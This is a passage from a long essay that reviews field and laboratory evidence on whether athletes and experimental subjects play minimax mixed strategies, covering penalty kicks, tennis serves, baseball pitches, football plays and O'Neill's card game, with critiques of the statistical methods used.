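Against each goalkeeper, the kicker scores at the same rate on the left and the right. But about half of the left kicks were against the better goalkeeper, compared with an eighth of the right kicks. The combined scoring rate is therefore lower on the left, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the kicker should shoot right more often. Sentana proves that with two opponents, the combined rates for left and right are equal only if the kicker sends the same proportion of kicks to the left against both opponents or scores at the same rate against both.

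The error would often go unnoticed at the sample sizes of the early studies. In this deliberately extreme example, a test at the 5% level with 38 kicks, the median in Palacios-Huerta's sample, would wrongly reject equal success about 15% of the time. With hundreds of kicks, a false rejection becomes likely. Pooling can also hide real failures, because opposite errors may cancel out, as they may in the tennis totals.

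Palacios-Huerta answered this objection by testing many random subsamples of each player's record. He argued that if a kicker such as Alan Shearer had been playing different games against different goalkeepers, the results should vary between subsamples, but the p-values barely changed. This check is weaker than it sounds because a random subsample contains roughly the same mixture of goalkeepers as the full record, so its p-values should be fairly stable whether or not the goalkeepers differ. His regressions bear more directly on the objection. They did not reject the hypothesis that a player's opponents were alike, but any two players met so rarely that the regressions could detect only large differences.

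Some predictions do survive pooling. If an inequality holds in every pairing, it must also hold in the total, whatever the mixture of players. Sentana's solution of the three-action game gives an example. Suppose that in every pairing the chance of a goal is

- *b* for a strong-side shot when the goalkeeper goes elsewhere
- *e* for any other shot when the goalkeeper goes elsewhere
- *a* for a strong-side shot when the goalkeeper guesses correctly
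- *d* for a weak-side shot when the goalkeeper guesses correctly
- *c* for a central shot when the goalkeeper stays put

with *b* > *e* > *a* > *d* > *c*. In equilibrium the kicker shoots down the middle with probability (*e* − *d*)(*b* − *a*)/*D*, and the goalkeeper stays there with probability (*e* − *d*)(*e* − *a*)/*D*, where *D* is the same positive number in both. Because *b* is larger than *e*, the kicker must choose the middle more often than the goalkeeper does. By similar reasoning, the goalkeeper must choose the strong side more often than the kicker.

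Both inequalities hold in Palacios-Huerta's data when central shots are counted separately. Kickers shot down the middle 7.5% of the time and goalkeepers stayed there 1.7% of the time. Right-footed kickers shot to their strong side 53.5% of the time, while goalkeepers facing them dived there 58% of the time. For left-footed kickers the figures were 51% and 57.5%.

Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose found their data consistent with the theory, including the prediction that neither player's direction should help forecast the other's, but acknowledged that their tests had little power. The pooling problem does not affect the inequalities, but they are a much weaker requirement than equal success, because many mixes far from equilibrium also satisfy them.

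### Twelve thousand penalties

*Game Plan* (Tuyls, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2020), a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and Liverpool Football Club, repeated the analysis on 12,399 penalties taken from 2011 to 2017 in leagues and cups in Europe, the Americas, Asia and elsewhere. As in the original study, kickers scored most often when the goalkeeper went the other way, and did better on their strong side when the goalkeeper guessed correctly. Goalkeepers dived to the kicker's weak side 38.5% of the time, compared with an equilibrium share of 40.8%.

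Tuyls and colleagues measured the fit by calculating how much either side could gain by changing only its own strategy, and found a gain of at most 0.4 percentage points. The same calculation for Palacios-Huerta's averages gives 0.5. The Tuyls dataset is almost nine times as large and was collected more than a decade later, but it gives nearly the same result for average play. That result still describes a population rather than any individual player.

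To get closer to individuals, Tuyls and colleagues studied 635 players with at least 50 Premier League appearances between 2016 and 2019. They described each player's passing, dribbling and shooting in open play with 18 numbers, then used a clustering algorithm to group players with similar styles. They calculated a separate scoring table and equilibrium for each of the four groups that had enough penalties to analyse (60 to 612 per group).

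In equilibrium, one group of kickers should have shot to the weak side 42% of the time and another only 32%. But statistical tests found no difference in how the two groups actually shot. Players seem not to have adjusted their mix to their own type, although one group had only 73 penalties, so both its equilibrium mix and the test are rough.

This smaller sample as a whole also fit equilibrium less closely. Premier League kickers shot to the weak side 50% of the time, compared with 39% at equilibrium, and one of the two players could have gained 2.7 percentage points by changing strategy. Within the four groups, the possible gain ranged from almost nothing to 5.2 points. Tuyls and colleagues warn that scoring tables based on so few kicks may be inaccurate. Noise in a table can make sound play look mistaken, so these figures probably overstate the players' errors.

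### Down the middle

The close fit in the large dataset depends on counting central shots as strong-side shots. When Tuyls and colleagues separated left, centre and right, play moved further from equilibrium. Kickers shot down the middle 6.1% of the time, about half of the 11.6% that they calculated for equilibrium. Goalkeepers stayed there 8.9% of the time instead of 17.8%. (Solving their published table directly gives about 14% and 16%, still well above what the players did.)

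Goalkeepers dive at nearly every penalty. This appears to be a response to where kickers shoot, rather than a bias towards action that makes goalkeepers dive even when standing still would work better. Against the shots that kickers actually took, a goalkeeper who stayed in the middle would concede about 90% of penalties, compared with 84% for diving to the goalkeeper's right and 81% for diving left.

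The kickers, however, passed up an advantage by not shooting down the middle more often. Against the goalkeepers' actual mix, a central shot would score about 89% of the time and a shot to either side 82% or 83%. In the older data, 87% of central shots scored, compared with 80% of all penalties, but there were only about a hundred central shots. If the players who shoot down the middle are unusually good at it, the gap exaggerates what others would gain by copying them. Kickers may also want to avoid embarrassment, since a central shot caught by a goalkeeper who has not moved looks more foolish than a shot saved by a dive.

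Tuyls and colleagues instead argue that players do not follow the three-way game, because left-footed and right-footed kickers have different scoring tables in it and players fit its equilibrium less well. The different tables are a good reason to analyse the two groups separately, but I don't think a poor fit justifies discarding the game. Kickers can shoot down the middle, and if researchers choose the list of actions that makes behaviour look closest to equilibrium, the close fit is little evidence that players reach it.

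Other results on this point conflict. Palacios-Huerta repeated his test with three actions for kickers who had shot down the middle at least three times, and still found no sign that success rates differed between them (p = 0.820). Sentana Lledo (2015), in *The Behaviour of Players in Games with a Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, found that professionals' success rates were equal across two actions, but not when more were added. *Further Field Evidence for Minimax Play* (2018) reports equal payoffs across strategies and does not reject random choice, which supports the theory.

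### The same two players, again and again

The most direct way to solve the pooling problem is to have the same kicker face the same goalkeeper many times. League football does not provide such data, so Sentana (2025) collected it on a training ground for *Testing mixed strategies in the field*.

The players were 15 to 19 years old and came from three youth teams of AD Alcorcón, then in Spain's second division. Sentana's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. Fourteen kickers and six goalkeepers formed 26 fixed pairs. For 15 minutes a day over three weeks in April 2016, the kickers took penalties in turn, as in a shootout. Each pair met about 10 to 16 times. Coaches told the players the sessions were part of their training, to encourage them to take the kicks seriously.

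With so few kicks per pair, separate tests would be very weak. Sentana therefore calculated a test statistic for a kicker against each goalkeeper and then added up the statistics. This method uses all of the kicker's penalties without assuming that the goalkeepers are interchangeable.

Pooling made a difference in one of the two younger teams. The test rejected equal success at the 5% level for two of the team's four kickers when Sentana treated all of a kicker's opponents as one, but for only one kicker when he kept the opponents separate. Pooling may therefore have caused rejections, as the theory predicts it can, but a changed result for one of four teenagers is weak evidence for a general claim.

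Sentana's published article describes the results as consistent with equilibrium, although the least experienced goalkeepers tended to copy one another's dives. The thesis version is less favourable to the theory, with two of the four kickers in the least experienced team failing the test of equal success even when each opponent was treated separately. Serial independence held for most players in all three teams.

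The thesis also reports evidence against modelling the penalty as a simultaneous game. In such a game, the kicker's and goalkeeper's directions on the same kick should be unrelated, because neither can see the other's choice in time. They were related at the 5% level in four of the 26 pairs, where chance would produce one or two, and three of those four passed the stricter 1% level. In two pairs, both involving the same inexperienced left-footed kicker, one player's direction predicted the other's perfectly. The kicker's run-up may have given the shot away, or the kicker may have waited to see the goalkeeper move. In either case, the mix of left and right would matter less than hiding the direction until the ball was struck.

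## Studies in which professionals depart from equilibrium

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) tests whole service games and concludes that Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and other leading players could win many more games by choosing their serves differently. Two studies of baseball and American football use far more data and also find that professionals depart from equilibrium, though by much less.

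### Solving a service game backwards

In a service game, the same player serves every point until someone has won at least four points and leads by two. Anderson and colleagues used records that volunteers compiled for the Match Charting Project. They classified serves as going to the receiver's left, right or body. Their main analysis covers ten server-receiver pairings among six former world number ones on hard courts, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing.

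The model describes the situation before each serve by the score, including whether it is a first or second serve, and by "muscle memory", the directions of the previous two first serves. Repeating a serve may make it more accurate but also easier to return. The score and muscle memory together give 298 possible situations.

For each situation and direction, the model requires the probability that the serve lands in and the probability that the server then wins the point. Estimating them all separately would take tens of thousands of service games, but a typical pairing had 100 to 200. Anderson and colleagues therefore assumed that similar situations share the same probabilities. This left 32 numbers to estimate for the outcomes of serves and 12 for the server's mix of directions.

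They then found the server's best response by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the game. Let *W* be the server's chance of winning the game. For a first serve in a given direction,

*W* = P(in) × [P(win) × *W*(point won) + (1 − P(win)) × *W*(point lost)] + (1 − P(in)) × *W*(second serve).

At 40–0, for example, *W*(point won) is 1, because winning the point wins the game. The computer calculates *W* for all three directions, keeps the highest and moves back to an earlier score. The score can return to deuce (40–40) any number of times, so the computer solves the equations for deuce and advantage together.

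If the server is mixing all three directions in equilibrium, every direction gives the same *W* in every situation, so any sequence of serves has the same chance of winning the game and this calculation cannot yield an improvement. But the best response that Anderson and colleagues calculated did much better than the players' own choices. Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. Across the ten pairings, the gains ranged from about 6 to 20 percentage points.

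The recommended serves are often simple. Against Nadal, Djokovic should generally aim first serves at the backhand and second serves wide.

### How small advantages grow

A small advantage on every point becomes a larger advantage over a game. Anderson and colleagues call this the magnification effect. If the server wins each point independently with probability *p*, and *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance of winning the game is

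*p*⁴(1 + 4*q* + 10*q*²) + 20*p*³*q*³ × *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²).

The first part is the chance that the server wins the game before deuce. The second is the chance of reaching deuce multiplied by the chance of winning from there. A server who wins half the points wins half the games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of games. Each extra percentage point adds less for players who already serve well. Going from 65% to 66% of points raises the chance of winning the game from 83.0% to 84.6%.

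By the same formula, if every point were alike, Nadal would have to win about 71% of points on his serve instead of 59% to raise his share of service games won from 71% to 91.5%. Anderson and colleagues describe the total improvement as the cumulative effect of many modest gains, but 12 extra points in every hundred is a very large improvement. In the earlier tennis example, a server facing a receiver who leaned left half the time instead of two thirds of the time could gain only 3.5 extra points in every hundred.

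Anderson and colleagues also argue that departures from equilibrium are easier to detect after converting point probabilities into game probabilities, because the conversion magnifies the gain. But it also magnifies the uncertainty, so it cannot by itself add evidence.

### Why this test rejects what earlier tests accepted

Anderson and colleagues mainly used a Wald test to check whether the three directions have equal chances of success in all 298 situations at once. A Wald test measures how far a set of estimates is from satisfying some equations, relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. When they applied it to the chance of winning the current point, they rejected equal win rates for nine of the ten pairings, all except Federer serving to Djokovic.

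Walker and Wooders combined all first serves from the same half of the court. Suppose a server's left serve works unusually well after a right serve and unusually badly after another left serve. These differences can cancel out in the combined win rates, but a test that accounts for the previous serve can still detect them.

The evidence against equilibrium depends largely on including muscle memory in the model. When Anderson and colleagues left it out but kept the larger dataset, the body serves and the second serves, the test rejected equal win rates for only two of the ten pairings.

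The strong rejections depend on earlier serves affecting the outcome of later ones, but the evidence for this effect in the same data is weak. For eight of the ten pairings, Anderson and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that muscle memory has no effect on whether a serve lands in or wins the point. For all ten, the simpler model of outcomes scored better on their model-selection criterion, which penalises unnecessary complexity.

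### Patterns that equilibrium allows

Muscle memory is much more evident in the servers' choices than in the results of the points. For nine of the ten pairings, the direction of a serve depended on earlier serves. Anderson and colleagues suggest that receivers anticipate this and adjust, which makes the effects of muscle memory harder to see in the results.

The earlier tennis example can show how this would work. Suppose that just after a left serve, another left serve wins 82% of points instead of 79% when the receiver leans the wrong way. The other three probabilities stay the same. Ignoring any effect on later points, the new equilibrium is:

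| | Usual equilibrium | Just after a left serve |
|---|---|---|
| Server goes left | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Receiver leans left | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Server wins, on either side | 65.0% | 65.5% |

The server is now less likely to repeat a left serve, even though both players are in equilibrium. The win rate changes by half a percentage point, which would be very hard to detect in match records. Muscle memory can also make the server more likely to repeat a left serve. If repetition instead improved the left serve by three percentage points when the receiver leaned the correct way, the server would go left 57% of the time.

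Equilibrium predicts serial independence only if earlier serves do not affect the payoffs of later ones. The frequent switching that Gauriot and colleagues found could be partly a sensible response to muscle memory. But people also switch too often in laboratory tasks that involve no physical skill, so a bad habit remains a good explanation, and data on serve direction alone cannot distinguish between the two.

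### How much of the gain is real?

Estimation error is the most serious reason to doubt the size of the reported gains. Suppose a server really wins 65% of points in all three directions, and a researcher has data on 100 serves in each. Through luck alone, the direction with the best record will on average appear to win about 69% of points. Always choosing it would seem to raise the server's chance of winning a game from 83% to 89%, although the true gain is zero. Anderson and colleagues report a gain of about this size for Federer against Djokovic, from 82% to 88%. They had several hundred of Federer's first serves to each side, which reduces the bias, but far fewer body serves and second serves.

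To check for this danger, they drew 500 sets of probabilities at random from around their estimates, and the best response still beat the players' actual mix. But these draws are centred on the same estimates used to find the best response, so any luck in the estimates remains. A stronger check would be to choose the best serves using half of the matches and test them on the other half.

Some of the test results are also hard to trust. The full test of equal chances of winning the *game* gave p-values of nearly zero for every pairing, but Anderson and colleagues warned that numerical problems could produce such results. They therefore ran a more cautious test at six scores, which rejected equilibrium for six of the ten pairings. Another test, which compared four fixed ways of serving, rejected it for seven. These last two tests gave very different p-values for Nadal serving to Djokovic, 0.526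 in the first and practically zero in the second.

The comparison of raw win rates has a similar problem. Andy Murray won 82% of the service games against Djokovic that began with a serve to the left, but only 50% of those that began with a body serve. Anderson and colleagues describe this gap as roughly ten times the standard error. Their standard errors appear to use all of Murray's games, about 140, although only about a dozen began with a body serve. If the standard errors are calculated from the number of games for each direction, the gap is only about twice its standard error.

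Anderson and colleagues later extended the analysis to 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface, including women and lower-ranked players, and rejected equilibrium in every one. The average gain was 26% of the server's existing chance of winning a game, which would raise that chance from an average of 73% to roughly 92%. The gains were largest for the less successful servers, who may choose their serves less well. But the database has fewer matches for players outside the elite, so estimation error could also produce this pattern.

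One of the journal's reviewers raised a different objection, that players have private information, such as their own health and stamina. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies use less information than the players have and still win more on average, which should be impossible in equilibrium. They are assuming that a serve would keep its average success rate if the player used it more often. If a player with a sore shoulder loses more points in every direction and also hits more body serves, body serves will have a poor record overall, even when they work as well as other serves on any given day. The same pooling problem affects penalty kicks.

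Anderson and colleagues found no significant change in the chances of success between years, or between the first set and later sets. This makes fatigue a less likely explanation, but differences between matches could still matter.

Receivers would also adapt, because a player who always followed the calculated strategy would become predictable, and Anderson and colleagues do not recommend it. The calculated gains therefore overstate what a player could sustain. They still count against the equilibrium hypothesis, which rules out gains even against an opponent who does not adapt. Anderson and colleagues also constructed a mixed strategy that would be harder to detect, and in simulations it still beat Federer's actual serving against Djokovic. They did not try any of these strategies in a real match, which they acknowledge would be the ultimate test.

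Anderson and colleagues conclude that players misjudge which serves work best against a particular opponent. If the gains are real, failure to plan ahead is not the main reason players miss them, because a server who maximised only the chance of winning each point would get within about one percentage point of the best possible result for the whole game.

### Too many fastballs, too few passes

Baseball and American football provide much larger samples. In baseball, a pitcher can throw a fastball or a slower pitch that curves or drops, and the batter does better if he anticipates which is coming. In American football, the attacking team can run with the ball or pass it forward, and the defence tries to guess which. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, analysed 3.1 million pitches from 2002–2006 and almost 128,000 football plays from 2001–2005.

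Kovash and Levitt measured a batter's success by OPS, a statistic that counts an out as 0, a walk to first base as 1, a single as 2 and a home run as 5. Batters averaged 0.753 when the final pitch was a fastball and 0.620 when it was anything else. This comparison makes fastballs look worse than they are, because pitchers use them more often when the count of balls and strikes already favours the batter. When they compared pitches by the same pitcher to the same batter at the same count, OPS was still 0.073 higher for fastballs than for changeups, a slower pitch.

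These figures include only pitches that ended a batter's turn. A fastball might help the pitcher later, for instance by making the next pitch harder to hit. Kovash and Levitt therefore looked at turns that continued, and found that fastballs also led to slightly worse results for the pitcher in those cases.

For football, they estimated how many points each play added to a team's expected lead at half-time or the end of the game, compared with the average play from the same position. Passes added 0.066 points more than runs, or 0.075 after adjusting for the teams and the state of the game. The advantage of passing was greatest in the first half, at about 0.095 points, when teams have the least reason to protect a lead by choosing runs, which use up more time and are less likely to lose the ball.

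Football teams and baseball pitchers also switched too often. A football team was 10 percentage points less likely to pass if its previous play was a pass. The effect was 14.5 points after an unsuccessful play and only 2.5 after a successful one. Pitchers were 4.1 points less likely to throw a fastball after another fastball. To isolate the effect of pitch order, Kovash and Levitt compared cases where the same pitcher had thrown the same numbers of each pitch to the same batter and reached the same count.

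The losses from these departures are modest. If batters did not react, a baseball team that cut its share of fastballs by ten percentage points would concede about 15 fewer runs a season, a reduction of 2%. Batters who exploited the pattern in the order of pitches could gain another 10 to 15 runs. Kovash and Levitt estimate that correcting both errors could add up to two wins a season. In football, if defences did not react, passing on 70% of plays instead of 56% would add 0.63 points a game, or about 3% of a team's scoring.

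They also estimate that a football defence could prevent about one point a game by anticipating switches, which is worth half a win over a 16-game season, but the calculation seems to contain an error. They assume that a defence certain of the next play would halve the average gain of 4.5 yards, that a defence certain of the wrong play would concede 50% more, and that partial knowledge has a proportional effect. Under those assumptions, a 60% chance of a run reduces the average gain from a run to 4.05 yards, not the 3.6 yards they use. The reduction in yards conceded is then 0.09 per play instead of 0.18, and the benefit falls to about half a point a game, or a quarter of a win a season.

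### The right average at the wrong moments

*Rational Inattention in the Infield* (Bhattacharya and Howard, 2022) suggests a different error from throwing too many fastballs overall. Across 6.9 million baseball pitches from 2008–2017, fastballs and other pitches had nearly equal payoffs on average, but unequal payoffs in particular situations. The study measured payoffs by how each batter's turn changed the pitching team's chance of winning, instead of by OPS, and it included pitches that did not end the turn. A batter is out after three strikes, so the number of strikes strongly affects the value of a good pitch.

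| Strikes so far | Share of fastballs | Benefit of a fastball, in wins per 1,000 pitches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | +0.5 |
| One | 61% | −0.1 |
| Two | 56% | −0.9 |

The difference at one strike could easily be due to chance, but the other two could not. Pitchers throw more fastballs when fastballs work better, but they do not adjust enough. Averaged over all situations, the benefit of a fastball was only 0.01 wins per 1,000 pitches, well within the margin of error.

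Bhattacharya and Howard explain this by the effort of paying attention. A pitcher has little time to work out the payoffs for every combination of score, count and runners, and so relies partly on a usual mix. If *p*₀ is the usual probability of a fastball and *p* the probability in a given situation, their model predicts

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = log[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] + (benefit of a fastball)/λ,

where λ is the cost of attention. When λ is high, the pitcher stays close to the usual mix. When it is low, even a small benefit changes the pitcher's choices. The batter faces the same problem, so neither player fully removes the differences in payoffs.

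Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Pitchers aged 30 or over responded less to the number of strikes, as did pitchers in games above 90°F (32°C). In the most important situations, where attention should be most worthwhile, differences in one measure of pitching success tended to shrink, although the estimates were noisy. Bhattacharya and Howard did not register their measures in advance, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove they didn't select measures that supported their explanation.

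They estimate that a moderate change in the use of fastballs at no strikes and two strikes would add about one win a season, worth roughly $10 million. This estimate again assumes that batters would not respond.

### Have teams corrected these errors?

Kovash and Levitt found that pitchers threw too many fastballs in 2002–2006, while Bhattacharya and Howard found nearly equal average payoffs in 2008–2017. The difference comes largely from the method rather than from pitchers learning from their mistake, because Bhattacharya and Howard could reproduce the earlier result in their own data when they used OPS and the earlier study's controls. Either pitchers were still making the same error, or OPS had exaggerated it from the start.

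Comparisons between teams are better evidence that analysis helps. Pitchers throw fewer fastballs with two strikes than with one. This reduction was about 6 percentage points on teams that had not invested heavily in data analysis, and 1.1 to 1.7 points larger on teams that had. The extra reduction is a small move towards the more successful pitch. The comparison does not show that any team improved over time, because teams that invest in analysis may differ in other ways.

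In tennis, the mix of serves changed significantly between periods for eight of the ten elite pairings, while the chances of success stayed about the same. Anderson and colleagues see this as a possible sign of learning or experimentation, but a change in the mix need not be an improvement. They expect wider use of statistical analysis to bring players closer to equilibrium eventually, and they take the growth of the analysis industry as a sign that many players have not reached it yet.

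## Laboratory games with professionals and students

In a laboratory, unlike in a match, the experimenter sets the payoffs and records what both players do. The experimenter can therefore calculate the equilibrium mix and compare it with each person's choices, and can also change one payoff while keeping the others fixed.

### O'Neill's card game

The standard test is the card game that Barry O'Neill introduced in 1987. Two players each hold a Joker, an Ace, a Two and a Three, and both show one card simultaneously. Player 1 wins if both cards are Jokers, or if they differ and neither is a Joker. Player 2 wins otherwise.

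If Player 2 shows the Joker with probability *q* and the other three cards equally often, Player 1 wins with probability *q* by showing the Joker and 2(1 − *q*)/3 by showing any other card. The two probabilities are equal when *q* = 0.4. In equilibrium, both players show the Joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time, and Player 1 wins 40% of rounds.

One player wins a fixed sum in every round, so attitudes to risk cannot change the equilibrium mix. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) explain in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* that earlier experimenters had to assume that a player's satisfaction rose in proportion to the money won.

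O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each. Their average choices were close to equilibrium, and he took this as support for minimax theory. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reexamined the individual records and found much less support. Choices were serially correlated, and several players responded significantly to their opponents' earlier moves. Brown and Rosenthal inferred that these players did not expect their opponents to play minimax, because a minimax player's past moves don't help predict the next one. Play also did not get closer to minimax as the players gained experience.

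The card players also failed Walker and Wooders's tests of equal win rates. *Nash at Wimbledon*, an earlier version of Gauriot and colleagues' study, reports that even professional women's serves fit the theory far better than the card players' choices.

### Raising one player's prize

The economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt changed a single payoff in a simpler game. Researchers have since given this game to language models too. The row player chooses top or bottom, and the column player chooses left or right. Payoffs are in cents, with the row player's listed first.

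| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium both players choose each action half the time, and Goeree and Holt's subjects came very close to that on average. The experimenters then raised the row player's prize for top-left from 80 to 320 cents. The row player should still choose top half the time, because the row player's equilibrium mix depends only on the *column* player's payoffs, which had not changed. The column player should now choose left one time in eight, which makes top and bottom each pay the row player 75 cents on average.

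The results were very different. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) reports that 96% of row players chose top, and that 92% chose bottom when Goeree and Holt instead cut the prize to 44 cents.

This game separated equilibrium reasoning from a response to one's own payoffs more cleanly than a zero-sum game could have. In tennis the server's payoffs mirror the receiver's, so the equilibrium can be worked out from the server's payoffs alone. Here the experimenter, not the column player, paid the extra 240 cents, so the game was no longer zero-sum and the row player's minimax strategy was no longer the equilibrium strategy. To guarantee an average of 75 cents whatever the column player did, the row player would choose top only one time in eight. Row players chose top nearly every time, although the equilibrium strategy was to choose it half the time.

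The row players may have been responding sensibly to the column players' choices. About 84% of the column players chose right, slightly below the equilibrium 87.5%, and against that mix top paid 85 cents on average and bottom 74. A small deviation from equilibrium by one side can thus justify a large one by the other. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, build on this idea with a model in which players usually choose the better action but sometimes err, and expect others to do the same. With risk aversion added, the model fits the results of a variety of such games very well.

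Each of Goeree and Holt's subjects made the choice only once, so nobody could learn from repetition. In similar games with repetition, row players chose the high-prize action about 59% to 64% of the time, still above one half but much closer to it. In the Chinese study, students at Tsinghua University played Goeree and Holt's own games for 50 rounds. With the 320-cent prize, the row players' average was only three percentage points from equilibrium.

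The study suggests that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another person's perspective, which this equilibrium requires. However, it compares its results with those of other experiments, and no group outside China played under the same conditions. Row players also earned less by staying close to equilibrium. In one session the column players chose right only 71% of the time, so top would have paid an average of 121 cents and bottom 68. The best response was to choose top every time, but row players who stayed near equilibrium chose it only about half the time.

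### Footballers play cards

Professional athletes have much more practice at being unpredictable than student subjects do. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) tested whether this practice explains why penalty kicks fit the theory better than laboratory games do. They had Spanish professional footballers and college students play two abstract games. The first had the same structure as a penalty kick, with payoffs taken from real scoring rates. Its equilibrium mixes were roughly 36:64 for one player and 55:45 for the other. The second was O'Neill's game, which none of the subjects had seen before.

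The professionals played both games almost exactly as the theory predicts, and the students did not. In O'Neill's game, the professionals chose the four actions 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4% of the time, compared with the predicted 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Their success rates were equal across actions, and their choices were serially independent. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that skill acquired on the pitch transfers to an unfamiliar setting, which would make unpredictability a general ability.

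John Wooders challenged this conclusion in 2010 using the professionals' data. *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment* (Okano, 2014) summarises his findings, including that many professionals were too close to the predicted shares. A player who draws each card at random will seldom hit 40% exactly. Levitt and colleagues found that no professional in the penalty game missed the equilibrium share by more than five percentage points. Even over 200 rounds, about one in seven players who randomised perfectly would miss by more than that through luck.

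Wooders also split each player's record into halves. Within each half, the professionals departed from the equilibrium shares more often than chance allows, but the errors tended to cancel out because a player who showed too many Jokers in the first half tended to show too few in the second.

Suppose a player shows 50 Jokers in the first 100 rounds and 30 in the next 100. The player matches the minimax rate of 40% overall but not in either half. A runs test would probably miss this, because the shift lowers the expected number of runs only from 97 to about 93, well within the normal variation. But an opponent who noticed the early excess of Jokers could exploit it.

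This undermines the claim that the professionals played minimax, but it does not explain why they differed from the students. To balance their choices toward a total of 40%, players need to know that target, and the rules of the game do not give it. The professionals somehow found the right overall proportions, while the students did not.

### Poker players, and footballers again

Levitt and colleagues repeated the experiment with college students, bridge players, poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker and footballers from three American professional teams. The poker players were a demanding test of the theory that skills transfer to the laboratory, because bluffing well requires randomising, whereas bridge involves almost no mixing. Eleven of the poker players had won a major tournament.

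The subjects played O'Neill's game or a two-card game called Hide and Seek, in which both players should show a red card two thirds of the time. They played 75 rounds in each role. In Hide and Seek the students showed red 61% of the time and the poker players only 56%. More than half of the subjects in each group played a mix that differed significantly from equilibrium. Among the poker players, 57% missed the equilibrium share by more than ten percentage points in one role and 75% did so in the other. About 7% of perfect randomisers would miss by that much by chance.

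In Hide and Seek, only about a fifth of the students and poker players failed the test of serial independence, and they were at least as likely to switch too seldom as too often. Players were again better at one skill than the other, this time at keeping their choices independent rather than at choosing in the right proportions.

In O'Neill's game the averages were again close to equilibrium, but between 20% and 45% of subjects, depending on the group, had mixes that differed significantly from it. The 32 footballers' averages were further from equilibrium than the students' or the poker players'. In one role, 63% of the footballers played at least one card at a rate more than ten percentage points from its equilibrium share, and in the other role 25% did. Over only 75 rounds, perfect randomisers would do so about 15% of the time, so only the 63% is far above what chance would produce.

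The professionals may have departed from minimax because they expected their opponents to make mistakes and were trying to exploit them. Levitt and colleagues tested this by having 34 poker players face a computer. Against 21 of them, the program began with minimax play and then increasingly exploited any pattern in their choices. The instructions warned these players that it would, but they still did not play minimax.

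These players lost little by departing from minimax play. They won 49.6% of rounds in Hide and Seek and 48.5% in O'Neill's game, whereas minimax play would have guaranteed 50% on average over the two roles. At a dollar a round, their errors cost them roughly $0.60 and $2.25 over 150 rounds. The experiment shows that a warning was not enough to produce minimax play, but it is weaker evidence of what the same players would do against an opponent who made errors expensive.

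The other 13 poker players faced a program that chose every card equally often, which is far from minimax in both games. In O'Neill's game they won 57.5% of rounds, and 12 of the 13 beat the program, although a perfect response would have won 62.5%. In Hide and Seek they won only 50.9%. Levitt and colleagues give 75% as the best possible score there, but this looks like an error, because the program's mix differs from minimax by one sixth. That can raise an opponent's win rate by at most one sixth, to about 67% averaged over the two roles.

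### Why the two groups of footballers differed

Levitt and colleagues favour the explanation that the games did not remind the professionals of anything they knew how to do. They asked 12 of the footballers whether the game resembled any other, and none mentioned penalty kicks. When they asked the remaining 20 directly about penalties, only five gave a clear yes. They also cite evidence that online poker players do equalise the payoffs of their actions when they mix in real games, which fits the same explanation.

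When asked how they took penalties, 44% of the footballers in the same survey described a pure strategy, such as always kicking left. Few professionals ever take a penalty in a match, so many of these players may have had no skill at mixing to transfer to the laboratory, which weakens the comparison. The two experiments with footballers differed in several other ways.

| O'Neill's game with professional footballers | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
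|---|---|---|
| League | Spanish | American |
| Rounds | 200 in one role | 75 in each role |
| Place | University laboratory | Team locker rooms |
| Opponent | From another team | Teammate |
| Goalkeepers | One in every pair | Five among 32 players |
| Screens to hide the cards | Yes | No |

Levitt and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which of these differences mattered, if any did, so their results do not establish that the Spanish players failed to transfer a skill. But the results show that professional experience is not enough in general to produce minimax play in the laboratory. The poker players are the better evidence for this because randomising was part of their job.

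### Two students are better than one

Some students can find the minimax proportions without professional experience. Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, had students at the University of Tokyo play O'Neill's game either alone or in teams of two. Teammates sat at one computer, talked freely and agreed on each choice. The analysis covers 36 teams and 36 individuals over 132 rounds.

| | Teams | Individuals |
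|---|---|---|
| Wrong mix, at the 5% level | 3 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| All mixes tested together | p = 0.266 | p = 0.0004 |
| Unequal win rates, at the 5% level | 3 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| All win rates tested together | p = 0.464 | p = 0.00006 |

The teams had three rejections in 36, close to the two or so expected by chance, so their mixes fit the theory well. The evidence that teams do better than individuals, who had eight rejections, is weaker. If the two groups were equally good, a gap this large would still arise about one time in five.

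Okano attributes the difference to teams being better at noticing mistakes. Individuals playing as Player 2 tended to lose with the Joker several times in a row, which teams did not. More individuals than teams also played all four cards equally often, which an opponent who notices can exploit. If Player 1 does this, Player 2 can win 75% of rounds by always showing the Joker, instead of the equilibrium 60%.

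Talking did not make the order of choices less predictable. The joint test rejected serial independence more firmly for teams (an average p-value of 0.012) than for individuals (0.092). Like the tennis professionals, the teams mixed their choices in roughly the right proportions but in a predictable order. Nearly all the teams that failed the test repeated their choices too often, whereas the professionals switched too often.

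Okano later applied Wooders's tests to the teams, and they passed. Their totals varied around the equilibrium about as much as chance predicts, and their first-half errors did not cancel out in the second half. By these tests, the amateur pairs fit the theory better than the Spanish professionals did. Okano had suggested that athletes might owe part of their skill to coaches and analysts, who help them as the students helped each other. But the teams and the professionals erred in different ways, which counts against a simple version of that idea.

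### Poker with the poker left in

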